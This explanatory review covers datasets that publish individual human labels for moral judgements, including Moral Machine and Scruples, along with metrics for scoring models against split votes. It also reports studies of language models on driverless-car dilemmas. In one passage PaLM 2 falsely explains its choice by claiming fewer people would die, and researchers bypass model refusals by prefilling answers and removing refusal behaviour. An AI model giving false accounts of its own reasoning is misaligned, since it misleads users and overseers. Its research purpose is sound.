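# Datasets and shared tasks that publish individual human labels for normative judgements

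## What disaggregated labels are and how models are scored against them

Machine-learning researchers train and test models on examples that people have labelled, such as a photograph marked as showing a dog or a comment marked as breaking the rules. They usually ask several people about each example and keep only the answer that most of them gave. Some datasets instead publish disaggregated labels, which show what each person answered, or at least how many people chose each answer. The practice matters most for questions about right and wrong, acceptable conduct and safe behaviour by AI systems, where people often disagree and no measurement can settle who is right. Datasets of this kind include the Moral Machine, in which visitors to a website chose whom a driverless car should spare; Scruples, a collection of Reddit users' verdicts on everyday quarrels; tests that put opinion-poll questions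 to language models; and sets of public ratings of how a chatbot ought to answer.

The labels come from paid workers, survey respondents, website visitors and forum commenters. Here, "rater" means any of these people, and "item" means anything they judge, such as an anecdote, a survey question or a conversation.

### Normative and factual labels

A judgement is normative when it concerns what someone should do, what is acceptable, or what an AI system should refuse, and factual when it concerns what is the case. "This dog is large" is factual, at least in form, and "this dog breaks the building's pet rules" is normative. Asking raters about the facts and then applying the rule by logic may not be a good substitute for asking them for the normative judgement.

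Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that shortcut in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They wrote four simple codes (a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for a forum), each based on three features, such as high sugar content. For each code, 20 raters labelled each of 2,000 images or text snippets under each of two conditions. Raters in the factual condition said only which features were present, and the researchers applied the rule afterwards. Raters in the normative condition read the rule and said whether the item broke it.

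The share of raters whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two routes by about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 20 for meals and pets. On average, the factual route found more violations in all four settings, so raters were more likely to report an offending feature than to judge that it broke the rule. Describing the setting to raters in the factual condition did not close the gap, and models trained on the factual labels predicted too many violations. Anyone building a dataset about norms therefore has to ask raters the normative question directly. Disagreement alone does not show that a question is normative, because raters also disagreed about facts, such as how big a dog must be to count as large.

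A second distinction is between the descriptive and normative senses of "morality". The descriptive sense refers to codes of conduct that people in fact put forward (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Morality*). *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) classes its collection of Reddit verdicts as descriptive. Each verdict is a normative judgement, but a finding that 60% of raters condemned an act is a fact about the raters. It doesn't establish whether the act was wrong or whether a model should repeat the verdict.

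### From ten votes to one label

Suppose ten raters read an anecdote about a man who looks through his partner's messages, and each says whether the man did wrong. Six say yes and four say no. The fullest record has ten rows, each with the rater's code number, answer, and perhaps age, sex and country.

If the publisher removes the raters' personal details, nobody can check whether older raters judged the man more harshly. If the publisher also removes the raters' code numbers, only a tally of 6 and 4 remains, and nobody can tell whether the four who excused him are the same four who dissent on the next item. This matters because a stable minority with its own standards can produce the same tally as scattered careless clicks. Dividing the tally by ten gives a soft label, the share of raters who chose each answer, which here is 0.6 for "wrong" and 0.4 for "not wrong". The soft label omits the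 number of raters, so 6 out of 10 looks the same as 600 out of 1,000, although sampling noise is much larger in the smaller group. The last step keeps only the most common answer, the majority label, which here is "wrong". This removes the consensus level (the share of raters who gave the most common answer, here 60%), so the item looks the same as one on which all ten raters agreed.

Anyone with the ten rows can compute every later form in the chain, but the rows can't be recovered from those later forms. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) sorts published datasets into four similar levels: a single aggregated label, a distribution over labels, anonymous labels from each rater, and labels from each rater with social and demographic information attached. It found that datasets were most commonly released with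 a single label.

### Why researchers began to publish the votes

The older practice treated a split vote as a defect. Researchers built a "gold standard" on the assumption that every item has one correct label, and they measured its quality by how often raters agreed, corrected for chance. When raters disagreed, researchers usually wrote longer instructions, improved training, had an expert decide the hard cases, or took a majority vote. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) criticized seven myths behind this practice, including that each item has one truth and that disagreement is bad. Its evidence came from medical sentences. All the raters saw a treatment relation in a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence about the wartime use of DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce, which only hints that antibiotics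 treat typhus, so the disagreement helped identify the vaguer sentence. Aroyo and Welty argued that stricter guidelines could have forced agreement only by making raters choose answers they did not believe. They instead recorded each sentence as a row of vote counts. They still classed a rater as low quality if that rater kept disagreeing with the crowd and generally agreed with no other rater.

Some disagreement comes from vague sentences, but on questions of offence or acceptability, raters may also understand an item and apply different standards to it. A majority vote can then repeatedly override the same people. Prabhakaran and colleagues looked for this in three datasets, on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, by measuring how well each rater's labels agreed with the majority label beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). For the emotion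 "disgust", 27 of 82 raters scored below 0.3. In the sentiment data, about a third of the raters, more than 450 people, also had very low agreement with the majority. White raters in that dataset averaged 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant gap but a small one compared with the spread within each group. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. The researchers acknowledge that low agreement can also come from careless work. Their most durable argument seems to be that only someone with the rater-level labels can find out which it is. They asked dataset builders to release each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, to add demographic information where they can do so responsibly, and to document how they recruited raters and assigned items to them.

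Tools for that documentation now include a metadata format that can record the number of labels per record and the raters' demographics, described by Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*. Research practice has changed more slowly. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven leading venues between 2020 and 2025, and argue that the "ground truth" paradigm still treats human disagreement as technical noise.

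### Scoring a prediction against a soft label

A model can also answer with a single label or with a distribution. Suppose one model puts all its probability on "wrong" for the case where the ten raters split 6 to 4 for "wrong", and another gives "wrong" 60% and "not wrong" 40%. Accuracy compares only the model's top answer with the raters' most common answer, so both models score 100%.

Total variation distance separates them. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

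TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

For the first model that is ½(|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. For the second it is 0. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A model that always assigns probability 1 to the majority answer gets a distance of one minus the consensus level, so its distance grows as raters disagree more.

Accuracy can also underrate a model. A third model that predicts 45% "wrong" and 55% "not wrong" favors the minority label and scores zero for accuracy, but its distance of 0.15 is much smaller than the first model's.

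| Prediction (wrong / not wrong) | Matches majority label | Total variation distance | Jensen–Shannon distance | Cross-entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | yes | 0.40 | 0.49 | infinite |
| 60% / 40% | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 45% / 55% | no | 0.15 | 0.13 | 1.04 |

Even an uninformed guess of 50/50 comes within 0.1 on this item, so a raw distance means little without a uniform guess for comparison. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pools 20 datasets of human responses, builds this comparison into its score. A uniform guess scores 0, a perfect match scores 100, and a model that does worse than a uniform guess scores below zero. Having few raters also limits how well any model can score, because even a prediction that matches the true shares will differ somewhat from the sampled votes.

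Cross-entropy, in the last column, is −Σ P(x) log Q(x), the average surprise at the raters' answers for someone who believed the model. The penalty for confident error has no upper limit. The first model's score is infinite because it assigned no probability to an answer that four raters gave. A perfect prediction scores the entropy of the human distribution, a measure of how spread out the votes are, rather than 0, which makes results on divided and undivided items hard to compare. The organisers of Learning with Disagreements, a series of public competitions on data with split votes, used cross-entropy in earlier editions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, replaced it after Giulia Rizzi, one of the organisers, and her co-authors showed in 2024 that it behaves counterintuitively. For labels without an order, they use the Manhattan distance, which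 is twice the total variation distance.

Jensen–Shannon distance takes the average of the two distributions, M, and measures how far each one diverges from it. *Threading the Needle* (2025) gives the usual formula:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

Here KL(P‖M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ P(x) log(P(x)/M(x)). The Jensen–Shannon distance is the same whichever distribution comes first, and with base-2 logarithms it ranges from 0 to 1. Some papers leave out the square root and report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for the first model would be 0.24 instead of 0.49, so readers have to check which of the two a table contains.

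Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared several of these measures in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. They favour "soft accuracy", which is the total overlap between the two distributions and equals one minus the total variation distance. The first model's soft accuracy is 0.6, meaning that it placed 60% of the human judgements correctly. They proved that one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence is never lower than soft accuracy (here it is 0.76), and they warn that it can be close to its maximum even when predictions are wrong. In their simulations, the correlation between the two soft scores was almost always above 0.9, while ordinary accuracy correlated weakly with soft accuracy at best, and in some settings not at all. This is a good reason to report both accuracy and a distance, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does for judgements about whether a text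 or an image supports a statement.

None of these scores distinguish between two possible meanings of a model's 50%. Lourie and colleagues point out that it could mean a 50% chance that everyone gives the answer, or certainty that half of people do. They trained models to separate uncertainty about an item from disagreement among people, but an ordinary probability combines the two.

### Answers that come in an order

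Many survey questions have answers on an ordered scale, but total variation distance ignores the order. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turns American opinion polls into a test for language models. It gives an example in which every human answers "a great deal", one model answers "a fair amount" and another answers "not at all". Neither model's answers overlap with the humans' answers, so both models have a total variation distance of 1, although the first is closer to the humans.

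Wasserstein distance fixes this by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With the four answers numbered 1 to 4, the distance is the smallest possible total of the probability moved times the number of steps it moves. If one distribution puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and the other puts it all on "a great deal", everything moves one step and the distance is 1. If the first puts it all on "not at all" instead, everything moves three steps and the distance is 3. If only 40% of the probability had to move one step, the distance would be 0.4.

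Santurkar and colleagues divide the distance by its largest possible value, which is 3 on a four-point scale, and subtract the result from 1. The first model then scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

The numbering makes every step equally long, so moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as moving from the third answer to "not at all", but nobody has shown that raters see the scale that way. Some answers don't fit on a scale, so Santurkar and colleagues compare refusals separately and place a final hedging option such as "neither" at the average of the others. Total variation distance remains the natural choice when the answers have no order, as in Scruples, where the options include "the author is wrong", "the other person is wrong" and "nobody is wrong".

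### Getting a distribution out of a language model

Human votes are recorded as counts, but a language model produces text, so researchers convert the text into a distribution to compare the two. They have three main ways of doing this, and the choice of method can matter more than the choice of model.

**Reading answer-token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The researcher shows it a question with answers marked A to D, reads the probabilities of those four letters, and rescales them to sum to 1. Santurkar and colleagues used this method, and it became the standard. Its weakness is that the probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two answers where people's answers are more spread out, especially in models trained on human feedback.

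A researcher can ask the model the same question many times and count the replies. If each reply is a single letter and the sampling settings are unaltered, the counts approach the token probabilities and are just as lopsided. The researcher can also ask the model to do the sampling itself by writing out, say, 30 answers in one string, though 30 draws give only a coarse estimate.

**Asking for percentages.** The researcher tells the model to state the distribution outright: 30% would choose A, 70% would choose B.

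*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared the three methods. In its first test, the prompt told a model how biased a coin was and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities for heads and tails were still far from the bias given in the prompt, while a string of 30 flips and a percentage stated by the model came much closer.

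They then tested steering, or prompting the model to answer as a member of a named group, on poll questions and book preferences. GPT-4's average total variation distance from the group's real answers was 0.550 when measured from token probabilities, 0.278 when the model wrote a string of 30 answers, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. A uniform guess scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than guessing by the first method and clearly better by the other two. Overconfidence was part of the problem, since flattening GPT-4's token probabilities with a standard correction reduced the distance to 0.273. The same correction barely helped Llama 3 70B, which went from 0.495 to 0.469. The string method also has a floor, because even 30 random draws from the true human distribution would miss it by 0.115.

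Later work has mostly followed these results. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages throughout. Hu and colleagues use stated percentages for models that have been through post-training and token probabilities for models that have not. Post-training is the stage after initial training on text prediction, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions.

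Stated percentages measure what a model can report about people, which may differ from how it answers when someone asks it directly. This matters for normative questions because a model could correctly state that 60% of people would blame the man who read the messages and still tell every user that he was wrong. Meister and colleagues found a similar gap in all five models they compared. The error was larger when a model had to produce 30 answers than when it described the distribution, by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Scores from different methods are therefore not comparable, even when they use the same distance measure on the same items.

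### Predicting a population and predicting a person

The scoring methods described so far measure how well a model predicts the way a group divides. Rater-level labels also make it possible to test whether a model can predict how a particular rater will answer. Leonardelli and colleagues run these as separate tasks, and the papers call the second one perspectivist prediction. In one of their items, four raters scored the one-word reply "hi" for sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6, giving it 1, 3, 1 and 2. In the population task, a system has to predict that half the raters chose 1, a quarter chose 2 and a quarter chose 3. In the rater-level task, it receives a rater's code number and has to predict that rater's score, for instance that rater A813 chose 3.

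A model that does well at predicting individual raters' labels may do poorly at predicting their distribution, and vice versa. If a model has learned that the ten raters split 6 to 4 but has no information about individual raters, its best guess for each one is "wrong", which is correct 60% of the time. Pooled, those ten guesses predict a unanimous verdict, at a total variation distance of 0.4 from the actual split. If the model instead guesses "wrong" at random 60% of the time, the pooled distribution is correct on average, but the guesses match individual raters only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Improving both scores together requires information about the individual raters.

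*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same tension between predicting individuals and matching the distribution of responses. It tested 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires, having them predict people one at a time and then pooling the predictions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked third and fourth at predicting individuals but ninth and eleventh at matching the distribution. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked second on the distribution and eighteenth on individuals. The general-purpose models that the paper examined more closely reproduced only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human responses, against 93% for Centaur. The test items are not normative, so the figures may not carry over to moral verdicts, but the two goals conflict for the same mathematical reason on any question that divides people.

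## Moral Machine choices about whom a driverless car should spare

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by visitors to the Moral Machine website about accidents in which a driverless car could not save everyone. The visitors came from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The team released the individual answers, but these answers are spread over so many different dilemmas that most analyses measure how strongly an attribute such as a potential victim's age affects decisions, and few measure how people divide on a single dilemma.

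### What each rater saw

The Moral Machine site opened in June 2016. Each dilemma showed a rater two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car stayed on course in one picture and swerved in the other, and each outcome killed one group and spared the other. In one example from Awad and colleagues, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving into a barrier kills the car's passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The rater clicked on the picture that showed what the car should do, and had only these two options.

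Each session had 13 dilemmas. Twelve tested six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. Three more attributes varied at random within those twelve: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

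After each session, the site showed raters a summary of their choices next to the average of everyone else's. Raters who started another session had therefore already seen how other people answered, so one version of the team's analysis used only each rater's first complete session.

The site inferred each rater's country from their IP address. From October 2016 it also offered a survey on age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. About a fifth of the roughly 2.3 million raters (492,921) completed it.

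The public release contains individual answers under anonymous rater codes, and country-level data. For the analysis, the team split each decision into two records, one per group, each listing the group's attributes and whether the rater spared it. Awad and colleagues allow others to use the data for new research, but Hu and colleagues, who draw on it for their benchmark, note that it has no formal open licence.

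### Separating the attributes

One answer reveals little about a rater's reasons. Someone who sacrifices three elderly jaywalkers for three younger passengers may care about age, about the law or about passengers. Conjoint analysis uses random assignment to measure how much each attribute affects a choice between options that differ in several ways. If young groups stand in the car's path as often as elderly groups do, and the other attributes are likewise balanced, any difference in how often raters spare the two must come from age.

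That difference is the average marginal component effect:

AMCE(age) = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

Suppose 200 raters each judge one dilemma in which the car can spare either a young group or an elderly group. Staying on course kills the young group in half of the dilemmas and the elderly group in the other half.

| Who dies if the car stays on course | Raters who spare the young | Raters who spare the elderly |
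|---|---|---|
| The young | 70 | 30 |
| The elderly | 80 | 20 |

Raters spare the young in 150 of the 200 dilemmas and the elderly in 50, so the effect of age is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The effect of inaction can be calculated from the same answers. In the first row 30 raters keep the car on course, and in the second 80 do. That is 110 of 200, so the effect of inaction is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Neither effect distorts the other, because each age group was in the car's path equally often.

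The actual figures were 0.49 for age and 0.06 for inaction. The 0.49 is the gap between two shares, about 74.5% and 25.5%, not the percentage of raters who favoured the young. It could mean that three quarters of raters always spare the young, or that most raters choose differently from one dilemma to the next. The rater codes are of limited help in distinguishing these explanations because a session contains only two dilemmas designed to test age.

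The calculation needs some exclusions and weights. Passengers cannot jaywalk, for example, so Awad and colleagues measured the effect of legality only where both groups were pedestrians. The size of the effects also depends on the mix of dilemmas, nearly all of which set unlike groups against each other, such as women against men. Awad and colleagues expected that giving equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the effects of five of the six character attributes and increase those of swerving, legality and being a passenger. The effects are therefore comparable only between people or models that faced the same mix of dilemmas.

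### Preferences across people and countries

Raters' three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The four characters they spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They showed weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

Raters' personal characteristics made little difference. In a regression with all six survey characteristics, none changed any of the nine effects by 0.1 or more, and none split raters into groups with opposite preferences. For instance, male and female raters both favoured sparing women over men, though the preference was stronger among female raters.

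Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 raters, put each country's nine effects on a common scale and grouped countries with similar profiles. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries.
- **Eastern:** Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, among others.
- **Southern:** Latin America, together with France and some territories with French influence.

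The preferences for sparing young people and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for humans over pets than the others, and stronger preferences for women and fit people. All the clusters showed a weak preference for pedestrians over passengers and a moderate one for people who cross legally. Language does not seem to explain the clusters, because they reappeared among raters who looked only at the pictures.

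These preferences correlated with several national statistics, at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Raters in individualistic cultures were more inclined to spare the larger group and the young. Raters in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. Raters favoured high-status characters more in countries with greater income inequality, and favoured women more in countries where women's health and survival were better relative to men's. The further a country was from the United States on a measure of culture drawn from the World Values Survey, the more its answers differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Awad and colleagues did not claim to know the causes, but took the correlations as evidence that the answers reflect something real about each country, despite the way the site recruited people.

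### How many people judged the same dilemma

The generator can produce 1,421,927 different pairings of groups on the six character attributes. Each pairing has 18 versions, depending on which group the car must swerve to spare, who is in the car and what the crossing signals show. This gives about 26 million possible dilemmas, so the 39.61 million answers average fewer than two per dilemma.

The number of answers per dilemma varies widely. Of the pairings, 1,168,629 test the number of lives and only 461 test age. Each attribute received about six million answers, so an even spread would give about 0.3 answers per dilemma on number and about 700 on age. The spread was uneven because the generator chose the group size first, and few one-against-one pairings are possible, so each of them came up more often. If it chose all sizes equally often, each version of a boy against an elderly man should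 have around ten thousand answers worldwide.

The Moral Machine can supply reliable soft labels for a small set of simple dilemmas. For the more elaborate ones, it can supply only the strength of each preference, overall or by country. A model may match those strengths without matching how people divide on any given dilemma. For example, a model that spares the young in 74.5% of dilemmas has the same age effect as people, even if its answers depend on details that no human rater would care about.

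### Whether raters wanted to choose between people

The raters chose to visit the site and are not a representative sample of their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues said policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, though they thought the sample resembled the internet-connected people most likely to buy driverless cars early.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, partly addressed the self-selection problem and raised another that may be more serious. They surveyed 2,352 people in quasi-representative samples from the United States and Britain. Some had to choose between two groups, as on the Moral Machine website, and their answers closely matched the website's results. This suggests that self-selection did not create the main pattern, at least in those two countries.

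The other raters could also choose to treat the two groups' lives equally, and most did. When forced to choose, 87.7% of raters saved women over men, but 97.9% of those given the option of equal treatment chose it for men and women. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every one of the eight attributes tested except the number of lives. In another study, 89.9% of 993 American raters would rather allow a car on the road that ignored age, gender and status than one that took them into account. Bigman and Gray argued that the website could not detect a wish for equality because inequality was built into its questions. If it had forced people to choose between Black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that would not show that the public wants racist cars.

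In a 2020 reply, Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The first two mentioned killing one group to save another, while the third didn't mention killing. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral version, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues noted that support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6% of respondents still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

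Awad and colleagues also published answers from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set a slider for each attribute after their 13 dilemmas. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. This was the most common setting for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and inaction, all of which had shown weak effects in the dilemmas. It was not the most common setting for species, number, age or legality. The sliders and dilemmas clearly conflicted only on social status, where users favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider. The slider settings support the original ranking, but each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on the choices that user had just made, which could have pulled the final settings towards those choices.

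Awad and colleagues pointed out that raters who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in their choices. If 80% of raters had done so, about the share who chose equal treatment on age in Bigman and Gray's first survey, the effect of age could not have exceeded 0.20, but it was 0.49. People who endorse equal treatment as a policy therefore seem to favour the young when they face a particular child and a particular pensioner. Neither answer is obviously truer, so a dataset that records only one gives an incomplete picture of what people want. The term "equal treatment" may also be too vague, since Paulo and Bigman later argued that people can understand it in different ways. They proposed the concept of impartiality instead.

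### From dilemmas to rules for cars

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving issued what Awad and colleagues called the first and only official guidelines for such choices. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the raters did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the raters' three strongest preferences. It also leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, which the raters strongly supported.

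Awad and colleagues argued that governments need to know about the conflict, because they will have to explain the rule when a car kills a child to spare an adult. They did not conclude that the commission should defer to public opinion. Bigman and Gray's results suggest that the conflict is smaller than it looks, since most of their raters endorsed something close to the ninth rule when given the option.

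The dilemmas may also have little to do with real driving. They assume that the car can identify everyone involved and predict with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues conceded that this is technologically unrealistic and said that how often real dilemmas occur is hard to estimate. They also noted that cars more commonly have to divide a risk of harm between road users than choose a certain death. The experiment did not include choices about risk, so its results are better evidence about whose lives people value in a forced choice than about how a car should brake or steer.

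### What language models share with people and what they exaggerate

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text, put them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, and computed the same nine effects. Each model chose which of two cases was "better for autonomous driving" in up to 50,000 dilemmas. Most models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but GPT-4's preferences were often more extreme than people's. PaLM 2 slightly favoured the smaller group. When Takemoto asked for its reasons, it often answered, falsely, that fewer people would die.

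bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models. The table shows some of the effects they report. A negative number means that the model had the opposite preference.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | above 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
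| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 | above 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Many models also exaggerated the human preferences for sparing larger groups and people who obey the law. Some OpenAI models had a weaker preference for sparing the young, with an effect of about 0.2 in GPT-4o and close to zero in later versions of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.5 in people. Models commonly reversed the human preference for sparing fitter people, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto interpret as protection of potentially vulnerable groups.

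One would expect a model that always gives the majority answer to exaggerate effects. If people spare humans over pets 80% of the time, the effect is 0.6, but a model that always spares the humans has an effect of 1.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto summarised each model's results as the Euclidean distance between its nine effects and those of people, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. They give no score for guessing, but a model that flipped a coin would have nine effects of zero, putting it at a distance of about 1.1 from the human effects they quote. The closest model, a version of GPT-4, had a distance of 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for models with public weights, so the typical public model was no closer to people than random guessing would be.

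Larger public models tended to be closer to people's choices. Among those with more than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the median distance was also 0.9. Newer versions were not reliably closer. The distance for Meta's 8-billion-parameter model doubled from 0.8 in Llama 3 to 1.6 in Llama 3.1. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash went from strongly favouring passengers (−0.7) to strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7) in a single update.

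Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of size on 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by about 21%. The fitted trend falls from about 1.4 at one billion parameters to about 0.7 at one trillion, and passes the coin-flip level at around ten billion. Size explained half of the variation, though the sizes of the proprietary models are estimates.

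Models that reason at length before answering made choices closer to people's, especially when the models were small. According to the fitted equation, reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and makes almost no difference at a trillion. Release date had no detectable effect once Takemoto accounted for size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the data could hardly show a slow trend.

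Refusals complicate all of these comparisons. The smallest Llama 2 gave a valid answer to about 80% of Takemoto's dilemmas in 2023, while the next size up answered almost none. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), a study of models fine-tuned on moral preferences, also reported frequent refusals at first. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) found that models answered readily about species and numbers but avoided sensitive topics such as gender. The researchers got around this by writing the start of the model's answer, ending with "it should save". When they removed the tendency to refuse from four public models, the answers came closer to people's.

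### Whether the language of the prompt matters

Jin and colleagues wrote 460 dilemmas in English, translated them into 106 other languages with Google Translate and gave them to 19 models, presenting the two groups in both orders. They compared the models with humans on six preferences, each measured as the share of dilemmas in which one kind of group, such as the younger one, was spared. Their misalignment score is the Euclidean distance between a model's six shares and the human shares, and it can range from 0 to 2.45.

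Only three models scored below 0.6, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. Even these results are weak, since choosing at random would score roughly 0.5, based on the published human effects. GPT-4o Mini did worst, largely because it tended to choose the same side every time. For example, it spared humans over animals in 100% of cases.

Answers varied with the language. Llama 3.1 70B always favoured humans over animals in most languages but gave animals more weight in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. Its misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Most models showed no significant link between misalignment and the number of people who speak a language, so speakers of small languages did not get systematically less human-like answers. Wording also affected the answers. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the dilemmas in five ways for two Llama 3 models, at least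 four of the five versions produced the same answer in 75.9% of cases.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, asked whether a model's answers in a language resemble those of the people who speak it. They created 6,500 dilemmas with the website's generator and used its translations into ten languages. The models' preferences again changed with the language, but no model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Every model's answers in Spanish, for example, resembled those in Western languages, although most Spanish-speaking countries belong to the Southern cluster. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the closest to people overall, but its root-mean-square error of 0.30 per effect was hardly better than the 0.32 to 0.34 of three models that answered more or less at random.

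The two multilingual studies produced conflicting results for Llama 3 70B. Jin and colleagues found it among the closest models to people, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto also found it relatively close. Vida and colleagues found it the furthest away, with an error of 0.67, and its answers favoured saving pets over humans and smaller groups over larger ones. The difference may come from the prompts. Jin and colleagues had the model complete a sentence about whom the car should save, whereas Vida and colleagues told it that it was a self-driving car and had it type the number of a scenario. If the model typed the number of the group it wanted to save when the number stood for the group it would run over, its preferences would appear reversed in this way. Vida and colleagues did not test other prompts, so their result may reflect a misread instruction as much as a moral preference.

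## Scruples and later datasets of Reddit verdicts

Unlike the Moral Machine, datasets of Reddit verdicts cover ordinary quarrels, and most stories in them have several judgements. The stories and judgements come from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Lourie and colleagues built Scruples from the forum's posts from November 2018 to April 2019. Its main part, Anecdotes, contains 32,766 stories and 626,714 votes.

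### From forum threads to vote counts

Forum users vote by writing one of five codes in a comment. The table shows how common each verdict was in the development set, a part of the data reserved for tuning models, and how accurately software extracted it.

| Forum code | Verdict in Scruples | Share of votes | Extraction accuracy (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA ("not the asshole") | the other person is wrong | 54.4% | 0.96 |
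| YTA ("you're the asshole") | the author is wrong | 29.8% | 0.91 |
| NAH ("no assholes here") | nobody is wrong | 8.9% | 0.92 |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | everybody is wrong | 4.8% | 0.96 |
| INFO | more information needed | 2.1% | 0.85 |

Lourie and colleagues counted only comments that replied directly to the post, to keep the votes relevant and more independent. Their software searched each comment for the codes and equivalent phrases. If a comment contained several, it took the first one, unless a word such as "but" suggested that the rater had changed their mind. Posters sometimes edit their stories after reading the verdicts, so the researchers used the original text, which a forum bot preserves.

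Scruples checked its label-extraction software against 625 comments labelled by hand. The software's F1 score averaged 0.92 across the five verdicts. F1 combines the share of extracted labels that are right with the share of real labels that the software finds. The software missed 14% of the "nobody is wrong" votes and 22% of the requests for information, so Scruples probably undercounts both slightly.

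Scruples publishes the number of votes for each verdict on an anecdote. The median anecdote has eight votes, although a few have thousands. In one anecdote, the author kept quiet about a friend who was cheating on his wife. Seven raters blamed the author and eight did not, so the label "the other person is wrong" had a majority of one vote.

### Paired actions judged by paid raters

The second part of Scruples, Dilemmas, has 10,000 pairs of short action descriptions taken from post titles. Lourie and colleagues paired the actions at random and asked five paid raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which action in each pair was less ethical. Five more raters judged each pair in the development and test sets. For one pair, all five raters thought telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library was worse than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. For another,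 the raters split 3 to 2 over whether making a roommate pay for food was worse than being hurt by a friend's abortion.

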